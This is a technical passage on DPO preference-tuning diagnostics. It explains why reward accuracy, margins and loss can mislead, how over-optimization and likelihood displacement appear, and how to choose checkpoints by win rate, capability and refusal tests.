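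In their results for standard DPO, ranking accuracy depended heavily on the pairs tested. The four DPO models ranked about 90% of RM-Bench pairs correctly when the better response also had the better style, but only 13% to 19% when it had the worse style. On UltraFeedback prompts from outside the training set, they ranked 76% to 87% of pairs correctly, far above the results for the 2023 models. Each of those pairs consisted of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses to a prompt, and the starting models may already have ranked many of them correctly, so the high accuracy doesn't show that DPO reversed any rankings.

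The comparison between methods is less reliable because Deng and colleagues assume that each method's reward difference has the same sign as the raw probability difference. With a length-normalized reward such as SimPO's, the signs can differ when the two responses have different lengths.

Besides the reference model, parameters shared across responses can also cause a wrong order. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses and a policy that has one adjustable parameter, so raising the first response's probability lowers the second's. The second response is the best and the third is the worst. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO gave the best response a probability of 48%. With 50 comparisons of the first and third responses and five of each other pair, it gave the best response only 21%, the lowest of the three. Real models have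 billions of parameters, but they also share them across responses, so a heavily sampled comparison could plausibly distort others.

### When to compute it and how to read the gap

Computing ranking accuracy requires no extra runs of the model, since the trainer already computes the policy's log-probabilities for both responses. It means counting individual pairs rather than using the logged averages, which a single pair with a lead of 450 nats can dominate.

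This check is most useful before training, on the reference model. The same pass gives $D$ for every pair, which determines the margin each misranked pair would need to be ranked correctly. At a beta of 0.1, a pair with a $D$ of 5 needs a margin of 0.5, which many runs reach, whereas a pair with a $D$ of 100 needs a margin of 10. Repeating the check on held-out pairs at a few checkpoints shows whether any rankings have changed.

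Suppose reward accuracy is 75%, ranking accuracy is 48%, and the reference model's ranking accuracy was 45%. Training has made the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one in most pairs, but has changed which response is more likely in only a few. This is normal for long responses of unequal length and doesn't need fixing. The gap between reward accuracy and ranking accuracy matters much more when responses are short and users will see the more probable one, as with labels, yes-or-no answers and the openings of refusals. If "Sure, here is" is still more likely than "I can't help" for half the unsafe prompts, the model will often comply, however high its reward accuracy. The gap also matters if the policy will later rank responses without its reference model.

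A gap in the other direction, such as a ranking accuracy of 85% and a reward accuracy of 55%, means that the reference model already ranked most pairs correctly and training has added little. Equal accuracies can be misleading too, because the two measures may be right on different pairs. Sorting the pairs by the reference model's ranking and the sign of the margin settles the matter:

| Reference model's ranking | Reward margin | Policy's ranking |
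|---|---|---|
| Correct | Positive | Always correct |
| Correct | Negative | Correct only if the original lead was large enough to survive |
| Wrong | Positive | Correct only if the margin exceeds $\beta D$ |
| Wrong | Negative | Always wrong |

Pairs in the third row that remain misranked count as successes in reward accuracy but as failures in ranking accuracy. Reading a few dozen of them shows whether the chosen responses are merely longer or the model still ranks an answer it should have learned to avoid above the chosen one.

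## Testing the training signals against the model's own responses

The four logged numbers describe how the policy scores responses that already exist, but users see the responses that it writes. The formulas for reward accuracy and win rate show the difference:

$$\text{accuracy} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\mathbf{1}\{m > 0\}\big], \qquad \text{win rate} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta,\;y_0\sim\pi_0}\big[P(y \succ y_0 \mid x)\big]$$

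Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, $m$ is the reward margin and $\pi_0$ is the comparison model. Training changes accuracy only through the margins, but it changes the win rate by changing which responses the policy generates. A response that the policy would generate once in a million samples can count fully towards accuracy but contributes almost nothing to the win rate.

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, ask which evaluations preference data alone can justify. They require that a response's score against a given competitor rise with the share of labellers who prefer that response, and that each response be weighted by how often the model writes it. They prove that only forms of win rate, which average an increasing function of the preference probability, meet both conditions. Reward accuracy and ranking accuracy fail the second. The proof covers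 only what preferences can establish, so developers still need separate tests of factual accuracy and safety.

### A lower loss with a lower win rate

When training uses fixed pairs of responses, the loss can improve while the model shifts probability to bad text outside the data. Zhang and Ranganath show that the problem can remain even with fresh samples and perfect knowledge of labellers' preferences. In their example, a prompt has three possible responses. Labellers prefer the best to the middle one 90% of the time and the middle one to the worst 60% of the time. Each comparison pairs a response from the trained model with one from the starting model.

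| | Starting model | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Middle response | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.001 |
| Worst response | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.199 |
| Published DPO loss | – | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Published win rate | – | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Recalculated DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Recalculated win rate | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.78 |

The published losses and win rates don't follow from the stated probabilities. The last two rows give values recalculated with a beta of 1, and model P still has the lower loss and the lower win rate.

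Model Q writes the best response 80% of the time, but two errors raise its loss. Its margin between the best and middle responses is 8.3, far above the 2.2 that corresponds to 90% agreement. It also places the middle response 5.5 below the worst one, although most labellers prefer the middle one. Each of these pairs contributes about 0.33 to the recalculated loss. Neither error matters much to users, because model Q writes the middle response only once in a thousand answers. Reward accuracy doesn't distinguish the models either, since each ranks two of the three pairs correctly.

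Model Q's loss is higher than the starting loss of 0.693, so a developer would probably have discarded the model. In a second example, both models have losses below the starting loss, at 0.59 and 0.64. The model at 0.59 has a slightly lower win rate and has moved slightly further from the starting model. These examples show that a lower loss doesn't guarantee better responses, but not that such reversals are common.

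### Over-optimization without a separate reward model

Researchers usually attribute over-optimization in RLHF to errors in the reward model. Reinforcement learning finds responses that the reward model overrates, so the score rises while quality falls. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov and colleagues found a similar decline in quality in their 2024 scaling-law paper.

They trained the three Pythia sizes from their length regression on the same summarization task, using DPO, IPO and SLiC (a method with a hinge loss), each at seven values of beta. At four intermediate checkpoints and after one epoch, GPT-4 compared the policies' summaries with the ones in the dataset.

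Win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved away from the reference model. Most of the loosely constrained 6.9-billion-parameter runs peaked within the first quarter of the epoch. Limiting training to one epoch, a common precaution against overfitting, would therefore have stopped these runs well after their peak. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO.

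To describe the curves, Rafailov and colleagues borrowed a formula from earlier work on RLHF:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

Here $R$ is quality, measured by the win rate, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. When $b$ is positive, the curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ did about as well as the formula. The study is therefore better evidence for a peak than for this formula. Because $a$ and $b$ have to be fitted to measured win rates, the formula can't replace testing the model's responses.

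The training signals did not identify the best policies. For DPO and SLiC, reward accuracy had little or no correlation with win rate. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models both ranked the pairs better and wrote better summaries. Among models of the same size, accuracy and win rate had no visible relationship. The loss did not predict win rate any better. Plotting models of different sizes together can therefore make accuracy look useful for choosing checkpoints when it isn't.

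The chosen reward had a more regular relationship with quality. As it fell on held-out pairs, the win rate first rose and then dropped. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that some fall is not necessarily a problem and is even necessary for improvement. Their data fit the first claim well, but the claim that a fall is necessary is too general, because the best run in the tool-calling study described below ended with a chosen reward slightly above zero.

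Penalizing length during training changed how win rate varied with KL divergence but did not prevent over-optimization. Performance still declined, and may have declined more sharply. A small simulation by Rafailov and colleagues suggests a more basic cause. They fine-tuned a simple network on one sequence of actions, then trained it on a single preference for that sequence over another. Under all three losses, both sequences lost probability, and some sequences outside the data gained a substantial amount. In DPO, the policy and the implicit reward are the same function, so errors in the reward on unseen responses directly affect what the policy generates.

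The main experiments used one task and models that are now small and old. Rafailov and colleagues found similar trends with Gemma2-2B and on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, but lacked the computing resources to test larger models. Their results also agree with Chen and colleagues' finding that win rate can fall while ranking accuracy keeps rising. The advice to test early checkpoints is more likely to carry over to other models than the exact timing of the peak, at a quarter of an epoch.

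### Warning signs in the next-token probabilities

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for signals that could reveal the decline without a judge. They trained two Cohere chat models, the 7- and 35-billion-parameter versions of Command R, using UltraFeedback and a private dataset of more than 100,000 pairs. They tried six settings for each of three losses. To compare the policies' answers to 433 prompts with answers from models such as GPT-3.5-Turbo, they scored both with a closed reward model and converted the difference into a win probability with the sigmoid function.

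Models with larger gaps between chosen and rejected log-probabilities did not reliably give better answers. In the 7-billion-parameter DPO and IPO runs, win probability could fall when the gap was very large, especially after 1,000 steps. The best results usually came from the middle of the range, where the chosen responses were not the most likely and the rejected responses were not the least likely.

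The gap in this study is the difference in average log-probability per token, computed without a reference model. The reference model's gap is constant on a fixed set of pairs, so this measure ranks checkpoints of one model in the same order as the average per-token margin $\bar h$ defined earlier. It can rank them differently from the logged DPO margin, which sums over tokens instead of averaging.

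Shi and colleagues propose two warning signs based on the ten most likely next tokens: a fall in their entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread among them, and a fall in their total probability. The invented example below uses three tokens instead of ten and rescales their probabilities to sum to one before computing the entropy in bits.

| Stage | Probabilities of the top three tokens | Total | Entropy |
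|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.70, 0.20, 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.02 |
| Moderate spread | 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 | 0.95 | 1.43 |
| Falling entropy | 0.90, 0.04, 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| Falling total | 0.30, 0.20, 0.15 | 0.65 | 1.53 |

In the DPO and IPO runs, entropy rose at first and then fell, often changing direction at about the same time as the win probability. Shi and colleagues suggest that the initial rise lets the model use good alternatives to the chosen wording, but that the tokens of the chosen responses later become too unlikely and other tokens replace them. Ren and Sutherland's squeezing effect would also lower entropy by concentrating probability on fewer tokens.

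The hinge-loss runs behaved differently. Their entropy kept rising, but the total probability of the top ten tokens fell, so the model became more likely to pick an unusual token. This can make the text switch between languages. A developer who tracked only entropy would have missed the fall in top-ten probability.

Both signs take little compute, but they need testing on each new setup. Shi and colleagues used peak learning rates of 5e-6 and 1e-5, at least ten times the rate in the three-epoch Zephyr run, which may have made over-optimization appear sooner. They also measured quality by a model's score rather than human judgement. They suggest stopping when entropy falls below a threshold, but it isn't obvious what the threshold should be. They give the maximum entropy as 1, whereas their formula with ten tokens and base-2 logarithms allows up to 3.3. A change in direction is therefore more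 useful than the level, and it makes more sense as a reason to compare samples than as an automatic stopping rule.

The study also found that models giving the chosen responses a higher probability did better on two sets of factual questions, but did not always have the highest win probability. One quality measure isn't enough, because the best checkpoint for open-ended answers may not be the best one for recalling facts.

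### Choosing a checkpoint for a tool-calling model

Tang (June 2026), in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, found the chosen reward more useful than the margin or accuracy. Tang trained Qwen3.5-9B to handle customer-service tasks, in which the model talks to a simulated user and calls software tools, for example to look up a reservation. Tang identified points where a successful and a failed attempt at the same task took different actions, and used those actions as the chosen and rejected responses, which produced only 161 pairs.

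He evaluated 16 DPO configurations on the 375 tasks of tau2-bench, varying beta, the learning rate and the number of steps. He published training metrics for three of the configurations.

| Steps | Learning rate | Chosen reward | Margin | Accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5e-6 | +0.03 | 2.83 | 93% | Best average task score |
| 150 | 5e-6 | −0.28 | 3.93 | 91% | Banking score fell to 0.01 |
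| 150 | 8e-6 | −1.16 | 5.05 | 94% | Severe losses on airline and retail tasks |

Selecting by margin or accuracy would have picked the run in the last row. Tang reports that configurations with a positive chosen reward improved the task score and that those with a negative chosen reward lost existing skills.

The pattern is plausible for this task because only a few tool calls are correct at many steps, so when a correct call loses probability, a wrong one is likely to gain it. But the failed runs also trained for longer, and one had a higher learning rate, so the negative chosen reward may just be a result of too much training. A general rule requiring a positive chosen reward would have excluded both Zephyr runs and all of the programming runs that Cai and colleagues tested.

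The evidence for the successful run is weaker than the evidence for the failures. DPO raised the average score from 0.338 to 0.355. In the airline and retail domains, where most of the gain occurred, 40 tasks improved and 25 got worse. If improvements and declines were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time. Tang chose this configuration because it scored best of the 16, and the training pairs came from the same tasks as the evaluation. He acknowledges that the results don't measure performance on unseen tasks and have no error bars.

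Pair metrics can also miss a mismatch between the prompts used in training and in deployment. Tang trained an earlier version of the system without a planning prompt that the deployed model received, and the task score fell from 0.349 to 0.296. Rewards computed without the planning prompt don't show how the model behaves with it, so test prompts should include everything the model will see in use.

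### When the signals did track quality

The margin was partly informative in another 2026 study, *Learning from Saturated Data* by Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on maths problems that it already solved in every sampled attempt. Because all the solutions were correct, they ranked them by signals other than correctness and paired the highest-ranked with the lowest-ranked. The results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, were as follows.

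| How the solutions were ranked | Margin during training | Problems solved at first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 67.8% |
| By the model itself | Near zero | 69.3% |
| By the model's certainty about each token | Highest | 71.2% |
| By a 30-billion-parameter judge | Steady growth | 75.5% |

The signal with the near-zero margin also produced the smallest gain of the three, which suggests that the model's own judgements gave it little to learn from. But certainty, which had the highest margin, did not produce the best accuracy. Certainty is computed from the model's token probabilities, so it may just be an easy pattern for DPO to reproduce. Hiss and colleagues also tuned beta, and the margins are hard to compare if the runs used different values.

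A separate experiment on hard arithmetic problems paired correct solutions with incorrect ones. In one run the pairs were chosen at random, and in the other the model selected the best correct solution and the worst incorrect one. Margins kept growing in both runs. Accuracy on new problems stopped improving halfway through training with random pairs, but rose until the three-quarter mark with selected pairs. The early growth in margins therefore coincided with real progress, but margins did not indicate when that progress ended.

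The clearest positive result comes from a different kind of loss, used in methods that directly optimize a form of win rate. Zhang and Ranganath tested 72 combinations of data and settings for these methods, starting from Pythia-2.8B. They found that training loss was related to the win rate on test prompts (p-value of about 0.00008), but found no significant effect of beta. These methods compute their loss on responses the model has just written, which removes a major source of the mismatch in DPO. The same kind of judge supplied the preferences and measured the win rate, so agreement with people could be weaker.

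A reward margin near zero or a reward accuracy near 50% after warm-up is a useful sign that a model trained with DPO has learned little from its preference pairs. Both metrics are much less reliable for ranking models that have all learned something.

### Accuracy of explicit reward models and the policies they train

Developers who train an explicit reward model face the same problem before they train the policy. They measure the reward model's accuracy on fixed pairs, but reinforcement learning applies it to whatever the policy writes. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) used a synthetic setting and found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the resulting policy. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies, and how well accuracy predicted performance depended greatly on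 how accuracy was measured.

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reports that the best language models came from reward models of moderate accuracy, not from the most accurate ones. Its experiments used reward models for the relevance, factuality and completeness of answers, and separate, highly accurate models as judges.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give one possible explanation. If a reward model gives nearly equal scores to all the responses that a policy is likely to write, reinforcement learning gets almost no signal, even when the order is perfect. They measure the spread of the scores by the variance of the reward over the policy's own responses:

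$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

"What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?" proves that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $v^{-1/3}$, where $v$ is the variance of the reward model's scores over the policy's own responses. Suppose a policy writes two responses equally often. If their scores are 0.2 and 0.8, the variance is 0.09. If the scores are 0.500 and 0.501, the order is the same but the variance is 0.00000025, so the bound is about 71 times higher. Experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters support the theory. In some cases, training on an imperfect reward model with higher variance led to better performance than training on the true reward.

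The spread of reward scores also depends on the policy, so a reward model that works well for one language model can be a poor choice for another. A practical check is to sample several responses per prompt from the policy that will be trained, then measure the reward model's accuracy and score spread on them. Reward models use different scales, so their scores need to be normalized before their spreads are compared. A reward model can give responses widely spread scores and still rank them in the wrong order, so a wide spread alone isn't a sign of quality.

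This theory doesn't apply directly to DPO, which has no later stage of reinforcement learning. It becomes relevant if a developer uses the implicit reward of a DPO-trained model to train another policy.

### A procedure for choosing a checkpoint

Zhang and Ranganath recommend choosing DPO checkpoints with a metric other than the loss. The over-optimization results suggest saving more often early in the run, for example after 5%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of an epoch. The starting model belongs in the comparison too, since every trained checkpoint may be worse.

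Each checkpoint then answers the same held-out prompts with the sampling settings and system prompt planned for deployment. A few hundred prompts are enough to detect large differences. For a win rate of 55% on 400 prompts, the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 60%. Estimating a win rate to within two percentage points takes about 2,400 prompts. If each prompt gets several responses, resampling whole prompts gives an interval that accounts for the correlation between responses to the same prompt.

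Judges should see each checkpoint's answer next to the starting model's answer, in random order and without knowing which model wrote which. A model judge can compare the answers in both orders, and the result counts as a tie if its verdict changes. For problems with definite answers, such as maths or code, the share of correct answers is a better measure than a judge's preference. Hiss and colleagues selected checkpoints this way.

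A model judge also needs checking against people on the same kind of task. One way is to have people label about 200 of the comparisons and see whether the judge agrees with them about as often as they agree with one another. Good results on one task may not carry over to another. Hiss and colleagues had a small model judge its own solutions, and its rankings had an average correlation with the larger judge's of 0.15 on simple arithmetic but −0.20 on GSM8K.

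Random judging errors pull the win rate towards 50%, just as flipped labels do with reward accuracy. With a 20% error rate, a true win rate of 60% appears as 56%. Systematic errors are worse, because they can favour the wrong checkpoint. Using a different judge from the one that labelled the training data also helps, since the policy may have learned the labelling judge's biases.

Length is the most obvious of these biases to control for. A logistic regression across prompts estimates how the result would look at equal length:

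$$\log\frac{P(\text{win})}{1-P(\text{win})} = a + b\,(n - n_0)$$

Here $n$ and $n_0$ are the lengths of the checkpoint's answer and the starting model's answer. The length-adjusted win rate is $\sigma(a)$. This regression uses answers that the models wrote, unlike the earlier regression of margins on length. The unadjusted win rate is also worth reporting, because longer answers are sometimes better.

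Capability and refusal tests catch losses that a general win rate can hide, such as the collapse on Tang's banking tasks or the drop in refusals when Razin and colleagues trained on pairs of refusals. The refusal test needs harmless requests as well as harmful ones, since a model that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Setting the largest acceptable loss on each test before looking at the results makes a bad result harder to excuse.

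The invented results below show how these measures can lead to a different choice of checkpoint than the training log would. Each checkpoint answered 400 prompts, and $b$ is 0.003 per token.

| Share of epoch | Reward accuracy | Margin | Win rate | Average tokens | Length-adjusted win rate | Maths score | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | all ties | 0 | 50% | 205 | 50% | 61% | 92% |
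| 10% | 66% | 0.2 | 54% | 210 | 54% | 61% | 92% |
| 25% | 70% | 0.6 | 61% | 225 | 60% | 61% | 91% |
| 50% | 72% | 1.1 | 62% | 290 | 56% | 60% | 88% |
| 100% | 73% | 1.9 | 57% | 340 | 47% | 55% | 79% |

The checkpoint at 25% is the best choice, although the training signals are best at the last checkpoint and the unadjusted win rate is highest at 50%. The win rate at 50% is only one point higher than at 25%, a difference well within sampling error, and the checkpoint at 50% writes longer answers and refuses fewer harmful requests.

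The winning checkpoint then needs a second test on new prompts, because picking the best of several checkpoints inflates its win rate, just as it inflates reward accuracy. If the two results conflict, judges' time is better spent on a larger comparison of the two or three best checkpoints than on another round with all of them.

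## Changing the training and reading the curves again

If samples show that a falling chosen reward is harmful, a developer can change the loss, the pairs or the amount of training. Most of the alternative losses strengthen the gradient on the chosen response relative to that on the rejected one. Chen and colleagues, who proposed rescaling the two gradients, worked out how much stronger it has to be.

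Let $a$ be the weight on the chosen gradient and $b$ the weight on the rejected one, so that a step moves the parameters in proportion to $a\,g_c - b\,g_r$. When the two gradients have a positive inner product, a small step lowers the rejected log-probability without lowering the chosen one if

$$\frac{\langle g_c, g_r\rangle}{\|g_c\|^2} \;\le\; \frac{a}{b} \;\le\; \frac{\|g_r\|^2}{\langle g_c, g_r\rangle}$$

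This range runs from 1.25 to 1.8 in the earlier example, where the squared lengths are 4 and 9 and the inner product is 5. DPO has a ratio of 1, so both responses lose probability. Both gain probability when the ratio is above 1.8. The range narrows as the gradients become more closely aligned.

The table gives the ratio for five remedies. The DIL-BCE loss scores each response separately. As before, $\ell$ is a log-ratio and $c = \sigma(-\text{margin})$.

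| Method | Loss for a pair | Ratio $a/b$ |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta(\ell_c - \ell_r))$ | 1 |
| Added likelihood term | DPO loss $-\ \lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)$ | $1 + \lambda/(\beta c)$ |
| DPO-Positive | $-\log\sigma(\beta(\ell_c - \ell_r - \lambda\max(0, -\ell_c)))$ | $1+\lambda$ if $\ell_c < 0$, otherwise 1 |
| DPO-Shift | $-\log\sigma(\beta(\ell_c - f\,\ell_r))$ | $1/f$ |
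| RC-DPO | DPO loss with rescaled gradients | $\lVert g_r\rVert / \lVert g_c\rVert$ |
| DIL-BCE | $-\log\sigma(\ell_c) - \log\sigma(-\ell_r)$ | $\sigma(-\ell_c)/\sigma(\ell_r)$ |

### Adding a likelihood term

The most common remedy adds an ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen response to the DPO loss. According to Shi and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3.1 and Nemotron did this to preserve the desired formatting and to stop the chosen log-probability from falling. Razin and colleagues prove for a single pair that the added term contributes $\lambda\|g_c\|^2$ to the rate at which the chosen log-probability changes, so it always pushes that log-probability up.

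The balance shifts during a run because $\lambda$ is constant while DPO's push shrinks as the margin grows. With a beta of 0.1 and a $\lambda$ of 0.02, the ratio starts at 1.4, which is inside the example's range. At a margin of 1.5 the ratio is 2.1, and both rewards rise if the gradients haven't changed. Chen and colleagues saw both rise in some runs with CPO, a DPO variant that has such a term and no reference model. The chosen reward should therefore rise, the rejected reward should fall less or rise, and the margin should usually grow more slowly.

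The size of $\lambda$ depends on whether the software sums or averages over tokens. For a 200-token response, a $\lambda$ of 1 applied to the average is the same as 0.005 applied to the sum.

Shi and colleagues added the term to DPO with four values of $\lambda$ at each of three betas. When the term barely changed the chosen likelihood, answer quality barely changed either. When it raised the likelihood, the answers did not reliably improve and could get worse. Across their runs without the term, a curve with a single bend fit the relation between chosen likelihood and win probability with about 25% less error than a straight line. A bent curve always fits at least as well as a line, but an improvement this large suggests that quality peaks at an intermediate likelihood. The term can therefore help a model whose chosen likelihood has fallen too far, but harm one whose likelihood had fallen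 by a useful amount.

### DPO-Positive and DPO-Shift

DPO-Positive, from Pal and colleagues' 2024 paper *Smaug*, adds a penalty only while the chosen response is less likely than under the reference model. For the worked pair with log-ratios of −6 and −21, a $\lambda$ of 5 subtracts 30 from a gap of 15. With a beta of 0.1, this raises the loss from 0.20 to 1.70. The quickest way to reduce the loss is then to raise the chosen log-probability. Once the chosen log-ratio rises above zero, the loss is the same as DPO's. The chosen reward on training pairs should therefore stay close to zero or above it. With a large $\lambda$, the rejected reward may also rise while the penalty is active.

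A penalty of this kind doesn't guarantee good text. Shi and colleagues used a smoother penalty with the same purpose in their hinge-loss runs, and the models' output still became more random.

*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) instead multiplies the rejected log-ratio by a number $f$ between 0 and 1. Unlike the DPO loss, this loss rises when both rewards fall by the same amount. With $f = 0.75$, for example, subtracting 5 from both rewards lowers the quantity inside the sigmoid by 1.25.

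The DPO-Shift paper proves that the change in chosen log-probability after one DPO-Shift step differs from the change after one DPO step by an amount proportional to $1-f$ and to a weighted average of the inner products of the two gradients. For a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, this inner product was positive in 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs. However, DPO-Shift also reduces the margin. As $f$ increased from 0.5 to 0.95, reward accuracy rose and the chosen responses became less likely. At 0.9 or 0.95, accuracy was almost as high as under DPO, and the chosen responses were still more likely than under DPO. Setting $f$ to 1.05 made the model write unreadable text.

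The evidence on generated responses is mixed. Yang and colleagues tried 16 settings with each of two models, including some in which $f$ changed during the run. Seven settings beat DPO on MT-Bench with Llama 3 8B, but only three did with Qwen 2 7B. At an $f$ of 0.5, the scores were 0.4 and 0.7 points below DPO's on a ten-point scale.

DPO-Shift did better in direct comparisons with DPO, but the judge saw the dataset's reference answer and was instructed to consider how close each response came to it. This favours a method designed to make the chosen text more likely. Yang and colleagues also report a perplexity of 4.5 on the chosen responses, against 19.0 for DPO. Perplexity is calculated from the average log-probability, here −1.50 and −2.94 nats per token, so this result confirms only that DPO-Shift made the chosen responses more likely than DPO did, as it was designed to do.

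### Rescaling the gradients

RC-DPO rescales the gradients without changing the loss. It multiplies the chosen gradient by $\sqrt{\|g_r\|/\|g_c\|}$ and divides the rejected gradient by the same factor, which puts the ratio at the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale. In the example, the factor is 1.22, so the chosen log-probability changes by +0.8 instead of −1, and the rejected one by −1.2 instead of −4. The gap grows by 2.0 instead of 3, so a slower rise in the margin is normal.

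In practice, Chen and colleagues measure the gradients only near the model's output and smooth the ratio over many steps, so individual pairs can still fall outside the range. This may be one reason most pairs still lacked the desired pattern in Cai and colleagues' programming experiment.

The largest published gain, with Mistral-7B, is hard to interpret. RC-DPO averaged 36.4 on six benchmarks and DPO averaged 24.3, but the DPO model scored 22.7% on ARC, a science test on which guessing gives about 25%, while its score on school maths was normal. A failed run with a different loss had the same scores as the DPO model on three of the benchmarks, which suggests a fault in training or evaluation more than ordinary displacement. With Qwen2.5-7B, RC-DPO's gain over DPO was 0.5 points.

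The result on open-ended answers is more encouraging. With Pythia-2.8B, RC-DPO had a length-controlled win rate of 70.6% against the baseline. However, the learning rate was 1e-4, ten times what Hugging Face suggests for adapters, so a DPO run with a lower learning rate might have closed much of the gap.

### Anchored losses

Some losses tie the chosen reward to a fixed level or control it separately from the rejected one. *ACPO* holds the chosen reward steady in image-and-text models and lets training act mostly on the rejected reward. Under standard DPO in the same experiment, the chosen reward ended at about +2 and the rejected reward at −25. The chosen reward was still above its starting value of zero, so the decline that ACPO prevented was from an earlier peak.

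DIL-BCE works like a classifier that learns to label chosen responses as positive and rejected ones as negative. In the worked pair, the weight on the chosen gradient is 0.998 and the weight on the rejected gradient is almost zero, so training concentrates on restoring the chosen response's probability. Under DPO, both weights would be 0.018. The DIL-BCE loss starts at 1.386, twice DPO's 0.693.

Separate control has not clearly produced better models. In Chen and colleagues' benchmarks with Qwen2.5-7B, DIL-BCE averaged 43.7 and DPO averaged 44.8. KTO, another loss with separate terms, may not restore a chosen response that has lost a lot of probability, because in Chen and colleagues' simplified form its gradient nearly vanishes when the log-ratio is far from zero in either direction.

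Another option is to replace the KL penalty from which DPO is derived. A more general penalty averages some function $f(t)$ over the reference model's responses, where $t$ is the policy's probability of a response divided by the reference model's. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) proves that such a penalty can limit displacement only if $f$ has its minimum at 1 or above. The KL penalty fails this condition because it uses $t\log t$, whose minimum is at about 0.37. The paper's own loss, SquaredPO, reduced displacement, matched DPO on standard benchmarks and was more robust to over-optimization. However, meeting the condition may not be sufficient to limit displacement, and the proof applies to the best possible policy, not the path that training takes.

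### Filtering out similar pairs

Filtering changes the data but keeps the DPO loss. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues scored every pair with the length-normalized CHES score and trained on the 5% with the lowest scores, whose responses were the least similar. They compared this with adding a likelihood term to the loss and with training on the human-labelled pairs.

| Training | Change in chosen log-probability, Gemma-2B-IT | Change, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusals |
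|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO on all pairs, with a likelihood term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on the 5% least similar pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the term |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |

A developer who used chosen reward to decide between the models in the second and third rows would have picked the one that refused less. After filtering, the chosen responses still lost a lot of probability, but that probability no longer moved to harmful answers.

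The likelihood term did help in this experiment by preventing the drop in refusals. This is compatible with Shi and colleagues' results because they tested mostly open-ended prompts, for which displacement is more likely to be benign.

Five percent of about 370 prompts is fewer than 20 pairs. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but refusals fell again when more than that was kept. Anyone who copies this method should also train on a random subset of the same size, to separate the effect of removing similar pairs from that of training on less data. For refusals, a simpler filter is to keep only pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer.

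The four logged numbers will probably look better after filtering because the remaining pairs are easier to tell apart. Measuring them on an unfiltered held-out set makes the comparison with the earlier run fair.

### Collecting fresh pairs

Fresh on-policy pairs address the main weakness of fixed data, which is that it can omit responses the policy produces. In the three-response example, policy A produced a response that was absent from the data 78% of the time. If a developer samples two new responses from this policy, there is a 95% chance that at least one is that response. A labeller can then judge whether it is good, and the next round of training can use that judgement.

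However, the refusal experiment showed that on-policy data doesn't prevent displacement. As a model gets better at a task, its two responses are more likely to be of the same kind, so on-policy sampling works best with a filter that removes similar pairs.

Cai and colleagues trained student models (models that learn from a stronger model's answers) with 7 to 72 billion parameters on programming tasks. In all 18 configurations, incorrect programs from a smaller model worked better as rejected responses than the student's own. The 14-billion-parameter student's success rate rose from 59.7% to 63.3% as the share of rejected programs written by a 1-billion-parameter Llama model increased from zero to 100%.

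In a separate test, choosing rejected programs that the reference model considered less likely also helped, which is hard to reconcile with the squeezing account. Using random gibberish as the rejected response helped little, so low likelihood alone is not enough. The chosen programs always came from GPT-4o, so these experiments tested on-policy rejected responses but not pairs in which both responses were on-policy.

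If each round uses the latest policy as the new reference model, rewards start every round at zero. Scoring each policy against the original reference model shows how far it has moved in total.

### Taking smaller steps or stopping earlier

Halving the learning rate halves the change that each small step makes to both log-probabilities, but doesn't change the direction in which either one moves. Ten such steps have roughly the same effect as five at the full rate, so the curves will look healthier at any given step only because less training has happened.

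Comparing the two runs at equal margins avoids this illusion. Suppose the margin reaches 1.0 at step 200 with the higher learning rate and at step 400 with the lower one. If the chosen reward is −0.8 at both points, the lower rate has only slowed the run down. If it is −0.8 in the faster run but −0.3 in the slower one, the higher rate was causing part of the fall.

Stopping earlier requires no new run if the developer has saved checkpoints. The early peaks in the over-optimization results are a good reason to try this first.

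### Readings that the remedy controls

A likelihood term can raise the chosen reward even when the preference labels are random, because fine-tuning on the "chosen" texts still makes them more likely. With this term, a rising chosen reward mainly shows that the term is working.

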